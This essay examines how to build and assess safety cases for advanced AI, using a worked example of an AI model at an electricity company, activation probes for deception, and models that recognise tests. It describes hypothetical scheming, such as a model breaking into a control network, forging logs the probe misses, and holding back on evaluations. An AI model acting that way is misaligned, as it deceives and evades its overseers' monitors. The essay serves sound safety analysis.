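Safety engineers often build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the surge will stay below five metres". Evidence is data, such as the gauge records. An argument connects a claim to the evidence or narrower claims that support it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a fourth component, the defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt part of the case.

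A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an old record that the sea once rose 5.3 metres at the hospital. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example if someone set the gauge wrongly. An undercutting defeater weakens the inference from the evidence to the claim without disputing the evidence, for example if all the gauge records come from mild storms.

When a model gets a related prediction wrong, the failure is usually an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens the support for the safety claim without showing that the claim is false. The surge model's earlier predictions for the open coast are still correct, but they are weaker evidence about the great storm than the engineers had thought.

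Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Developers first make the positive case, then search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) together with people who want to find them, and then decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

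This rule is strict, since one unexplained gauge reading suspends the whole case, even though the same reading only raised the calculated probability of danger from 4.9% to 9%. The rule and the calculation are compatible because the rule determines what the engineers may claim while they investigate, and the calculation helps them decide how urgently to investigate.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater should restore confidence to its earlier level or raise it above that level. In the river-mouth example, the survey only restored the engineers' confidence, but a correct new prediction on the open coast increased it.

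### Putting a figure on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a published template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. One part concerns new types of attack. Because nobody can test for these in advance, the developer would watch for them after release and take the system offline within seven days if one appeared. Barrett and colleagues divide this limit into one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to take the system offline.

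These add up to seven days only if there are no delays between them, so the developer has to claim explicitly that there are none. The evidence for the last step is a successful rehearsal of the shutdown. Its defeater is evidence that the company would not follow the procedure under real pressure.

Counting the claims that each piece of evidence is relevant, this small part of the case has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, overall confidence is the product of the confidences in each. To be 95% confident overall, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A complete case might have 70 components. At 99.3% each, overall confidence would be 61%, and the developer would need to be about 99.93% confident in each component to reach 95%.

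The components may not be independent, because the same team and budget may be responsible for all three steps. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. If each component has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the total doubt can't exceed 4.9%, however the errors are linked. But this method soon becomes useless when the components are less certain. Barrett and colleagues invented modest figures, including 60% for detecting every new attack within a day. Multiplying them gave an overall confidence of about 20%, while adding up the doubts gave a confidence of zero.

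Both methods also penalise thoroughness, since every extra claim that is less than certain lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely little on the final figure and use the method mainly for comparisons. In the same example, settling the doubt about detection would raise that component from 60% to 85% and multiply the total by about 1.4. Settling the doubt about the shutdown would raise its component from 80% to 90% and multiply the total by only about 1.1. If both took the same effort, the developer should start with detection.

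Someone still has to supply the figures. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies gave probabilities, saw a summary of one another's answers and revised their estimates until they roughly agreed. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely than did those of Metaculus, an online forecasting community.

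The panel then judged eight defeaters in the cyberattack template. It gave seven of them a 62 to 73% chance of being valid, including the worry that developers have a motive not to shut a system down. Repeating this ten times changed the estimates by only a few percentage points. The method is therefore reproducible, but 50 copies of one model probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

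Many practitioners doubt that such figures are worth having. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods, and one had a positive view.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues object to the same template for a different reason. Its writers cite evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but give no argument for why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues expanded this claim, and the assumption about delays became visible only when they wrote out the argument.

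Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. They recommend starting with the possible harms, reducing each one during development, and recording what remains. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Under the approach Feakins and colleagues recommend, a named person would have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

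Habli, a co-author of that critique, also helped write a more constructive proposal at the University of York, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Under this proposal, a safety case should be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety openly against other values, such as fairness. An integrated case connects the technical evidence with the social and ethical questions. A grounded case uses established safety practice, such as starting from hazards.

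Their structure has separate arguments for ethics, the wider system, any model trained for a single purpose, and any general-purpose model. They insist on an argument about the wider system because a general-purpose model can't cause harm by itself. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon is dangerous only if someone with hostile intentions and the necessary materials can use it.

How much a failed prediction matters depends partly on how the model is deployed, so a safety case that covers only the model can't establish how serious the failure is. If a model turns out to be better at hacking than its developer forecast, the error may be serious for a model with access to a bank's computers and unimportant for one that can only write text for a person to read.

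### A worked example

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI model to repair software on its office computers for six months, with one update after three months. The company fears the model might get into the network that controls the power supply and cause a blackout. It will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of this over the six months.

The developer argues that a blackout requires the model to try to break in, to succeed, and to go unnoticed until it is too late. It puts these chances at 1%, 4% and 5%, which gives

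0.01 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

The 4% is the developer's forecast, from a fitted scaling curve, of how often the updated model would get into a copy of the control network. The present model gets in on 2% of attempts. The 5% is the share of the model's lies that a probe of its activations missed in test conversations. The developer assumes that a model breaking into the network would have to deceive people about its work, and that an alarm from the probe would let staff stop it.

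Before checking further, the developer writes down which failures would count against the forecast and the probe. The forecast is in doubt if the model beats a prediction on any related security test by more than five percentage points. If the model does worse than predicted, the method is unreliable, but the error is on the safe side. The probe is in doubt if it catches less than 90% of any new kind of deception.

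Both then fail a check. Before the present model existed, the same forecasting method predicted that the model would find 30% of the flaws in a collection of programs, but the model finds 45%. The probe catches only 70% of false reports about finished work.

To diagnose the first failure, the developer trains a copy of the model with the previous training method. The copy finds 31% of the flaws, so the new method explains nearly all of the error. This does not make the forecast for the control network reliable, because that forecast also assumes that training stays the same, and the developer will use the new method for the update too.

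The probe might have failed because its training data contained only lies told in conversation. The developer adds examples of false work reports and predicts that the new probe will also catch 90% of forged log files, which are not in its training data. The new probe catches 94% of false reports but only 72% of forged logs, so the repair worked only for the kind of deception the developer added. The original claim assumed that one internal pattern marks deception in general. The claim about the control network depends on the same assumption, because nobody knows what form deception would take there.

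Both errors make the model look safer than it is, so the developer has to check the margin. The table is based on the assumptions that the updated model's estimated chance of breaking in is too low by the same factor as the failed forecast (45 ÷ 30 = 1.5), and that the probe misses 30% of unfamiliar deception.

| What is wrong | Chance of succeeding | Chance of going unnoticed | Chance of a blackout |
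|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 5% | 1 in 50,000 |
| The forecast only | 6% | 5% | 1 in 33,000 |
| The probe only | 4% | 30% | 1 in 8,300 |
| Both | 6% | 30% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Both, if a break-in requires finding three flaws | 13.5% | 30% | 1 in 2,500 |

The margin covers the forecasting error alone, but not the error in the probe. In the last row, the factor of 1.5 applies three times.

The original case therefore fails, but the developer could defend a narrower one. If the claim covers only the current model, the developer can replace the forecast with the measured 2%. The chance of a blackout is then about 1 in 17,000, even if the probe misses 30%. Permission would end at the update unless the developer tested the new model first. The developer should also withdraw the claim that the probe detects deception in general, though the company can still use the probe as an alarm.

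Developers sometimes lower their stated confidence in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The stated reason is greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents involved related behaviour, not the catastrophic harm itself.

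### When separate evidence fails together

The narrower case still multiplies three chances as if their errors were unrelated. Climate scientists also have to ask whether errors are related when many models give the same answer. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker finds that one can't infer from the agreement of present climate models that an interesting hypothesis about future climate is probably true, or that confidence in it should increase significantly. The usual explanation is that the models are not independent enough and may all be wrong for the same reason. Armour's team found a shared error of this kind in the relation between recent warming and climate sensitivity.

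Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that this explanation requires too much independence. If several models each do better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, their agreement usually supports the answer, even if they have a lot in common.

Suppose each of two tests passes 90% of safe AI systems and 10% of unsafe ones. If the tests fail independently, a safe system is 81 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass both (0.81 ÷ 0.01). If one cause decides both results, it is only 9 times as likely, the same as with one test. Dethier is right that agreement is still some evidence, but a developer who used 81 when the true figure was 9 would underestimate the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine.

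Dethier also argues that agreement among models is little help in choosing between answers that overlap. If every climate model gives a sensitivity of about 3 °C, the results fit both a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and a range of 2 to 5 °C. Similarly, when a system passes every test, the results may fit both a risk below 1 in 1,000 and a risk below 1 in 100,000. The developer can't choose the smaller figure just because all the tests agree.

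An AI model that suspects it is being tested could spoil several kinds of evidence at once. It might hold back when the developer measures its hacking ability and behave well when the developer tests whether it would misuse its access. A probe trained on lies from staged conversations may miss the model's internal state during real deception.

In the electricity example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the model recognises the tests and holds back. If it does, its real chance of succeeding is 50% and its chance of going unnoticed is 60%. The total chance of a blackout is then

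0.9 × (0.01 × 0.02 × 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.00035,

or about 1 in 2,800, far above the company's limit. This still assumes a 1% chance that the model tries to break in, and that estimate may come from tests the model recognised.

Evidence for this concern appears in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for internal signs that the model thought it was in a test. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the suspicion was connected to a specific choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

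Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changes behaviour. A model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. If developers could show that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the suspicion would matter much less.

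One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. One of the report's main claims is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four narrower claims support it, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models received, and tests of their alignment. In each, Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable only if they would not all be wrong together. A model that recognises tests may undermine the evidence about training less than it undermines the alignment tests.

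### When other evidence makes up for a weak model

The electricity company can protect itself better with evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Suppose it removes every connection between its offices and the control network, and after an inspection there is still a 1% chance that it missed one. If the model can't cause a blackout without a connection, the chance of a blackout falls from 1 in 2,800 to about 1 in 280,000. The forecast and the probe could then both be badly wrong without pushing the risk above the limit.

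Another test of the model would help much less. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁).

If the developer is already 99% sure that the model will pass another test, a pass can raise confidence in a claim from, for example, 80% to at most 80.8%. Confidence should rise more if an inspection finds no connection between the known failures and the claim when it could easily have found one.

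Other evidence can make up for a weak model if that evidence supports the same claim without relying on the assumption that failed. For example, when recent warming no longer gave scientists a good reason to rule out a high climate sensitivity, they still had evidence from past climates. The inspection supports only the claim about blackouts, however, and the model could still do damage on the office computers. If the model could persuade an employee to carry a file to the control network, the barrier would also depend partly on the model's abilities.

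### How much confidence is enough?

The company's limit of 1 in 10,000 has to come from somewhere. Suppose a blackout would cost $10 billion, and refusing a safe model would cost $1 million in delayed repairs. If p is the chance of a blackout, the expected costs of the two mistakes are equal when

p × 10 billion = (1 − p) × 1 million,

which gives a p of about 1 in 10,000. If a blackout cost only $100 million, the limit would be about 1 in 100. The evidence required therefore depends on the cost of each mistake, and no amount of data about the model can determine the limit.

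Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists should consider the consequences of error when deciding how much evidence is enough. They can't avoid such choices by only reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others, she argues, because similar choices arise while they are producing the evidence. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed cancer. Someone who worries more about missing a cancer will count more of the doubtful slides as cancerous.

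Anthropic made a comparable choice in its audits when it counted transcripts as affected by suspicion only if they scored 6 or more. With a cut-off of 5, the share of affected transcripts would have been the same or higher. Someone mainly worried about trusting a deceptive model has reason to prefer the lower cut-off and to report both figures.

Barrett and colleagues agree that the required confidence should increase with the possible harm. The car and aircraft industries have standards that specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but developers of the most advanced AI models have no such standard and must decide for themselves. This is a problem because the developer bears much of the loss from a delay, whereas other people may bear most of the harm from a disaster.

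British safety law uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". According to Feakins and colleagues, an organisation may stop reducing a risk when the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. They think the principle makes it easier to assess the risk of an existential catastrophe, whose severity might seem infinite even if its chance is negligible. But for anyone who treated the severity as infinite, no effort would be disproportionate, so someone still has to judge more specifically what is practicable.

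### Who should choose the tests?

A developer writing its own safety case wants to conclude that its model is safe. For example, it may choose a hacking test that is too hard for the model and take the failure as proof that the model can't hack. Barrett and colleagues recommend having other people look for defeaters, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite a missile defence system whose external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, as they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

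Barrett and colleagues compare this arrangement to a court, where the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely cancel out. But a court also has a judge to decide the case. If the developer's executives make the final decision instead, outsiders can expose a flaw but can't stop the release.

Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, relying partly on information Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these conditions, which helps readers judge its independence. It later published a broader assessment based on much more internal information.

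It would be reasonable for the developer to write down its neighbouring predictions and for outsiders to choose which ones to check. In the electricity example, the developer tested its probe on conversations, where it worked well. Someone trying to break the safety case would probably have started with forged logs. Outsiders would need enough access to run such tests, and a regulator or customer would need the power to refuse a system that failed them.

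### Are strong safety cases possible yet?

Some researchers think developers can't yet make a strong enough safety case for very capable systems. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), rated sixteen types of argument on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could provide, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three, and the researchers expected strong arguments for such systems to need further research. Barrett and colleagues' arithmetic seems to support this view, although they leave open whether better methods could provide the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

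Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases themselves. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks they make people reason worse. For example, a company that must produce an argument for safety may start to believe it. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues think this criticism applies to how AI developers currently use safety cases, and that building the argument helps developers notice missing steps. The electricity example supports them, because a list of test results would not have shown that the case depended on multiplying three probabilities, or that one cause could make all three wrong.

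Their reply would be stronger if there were good evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little such evidence, and that industries adopt the method mainly because it seems sensible. They also cite the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, after which a review warned that safety cases can become mere paperwork.

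An incomplete safety case can still help people decide what to test next and where to limit a system's use. It becomes dangerous when a developer treats the finished document as permission to release the system. The developer can make this less likely by publishing the unresolved defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) alongside the main claim, and by stating in advance which of them would prevent a release.
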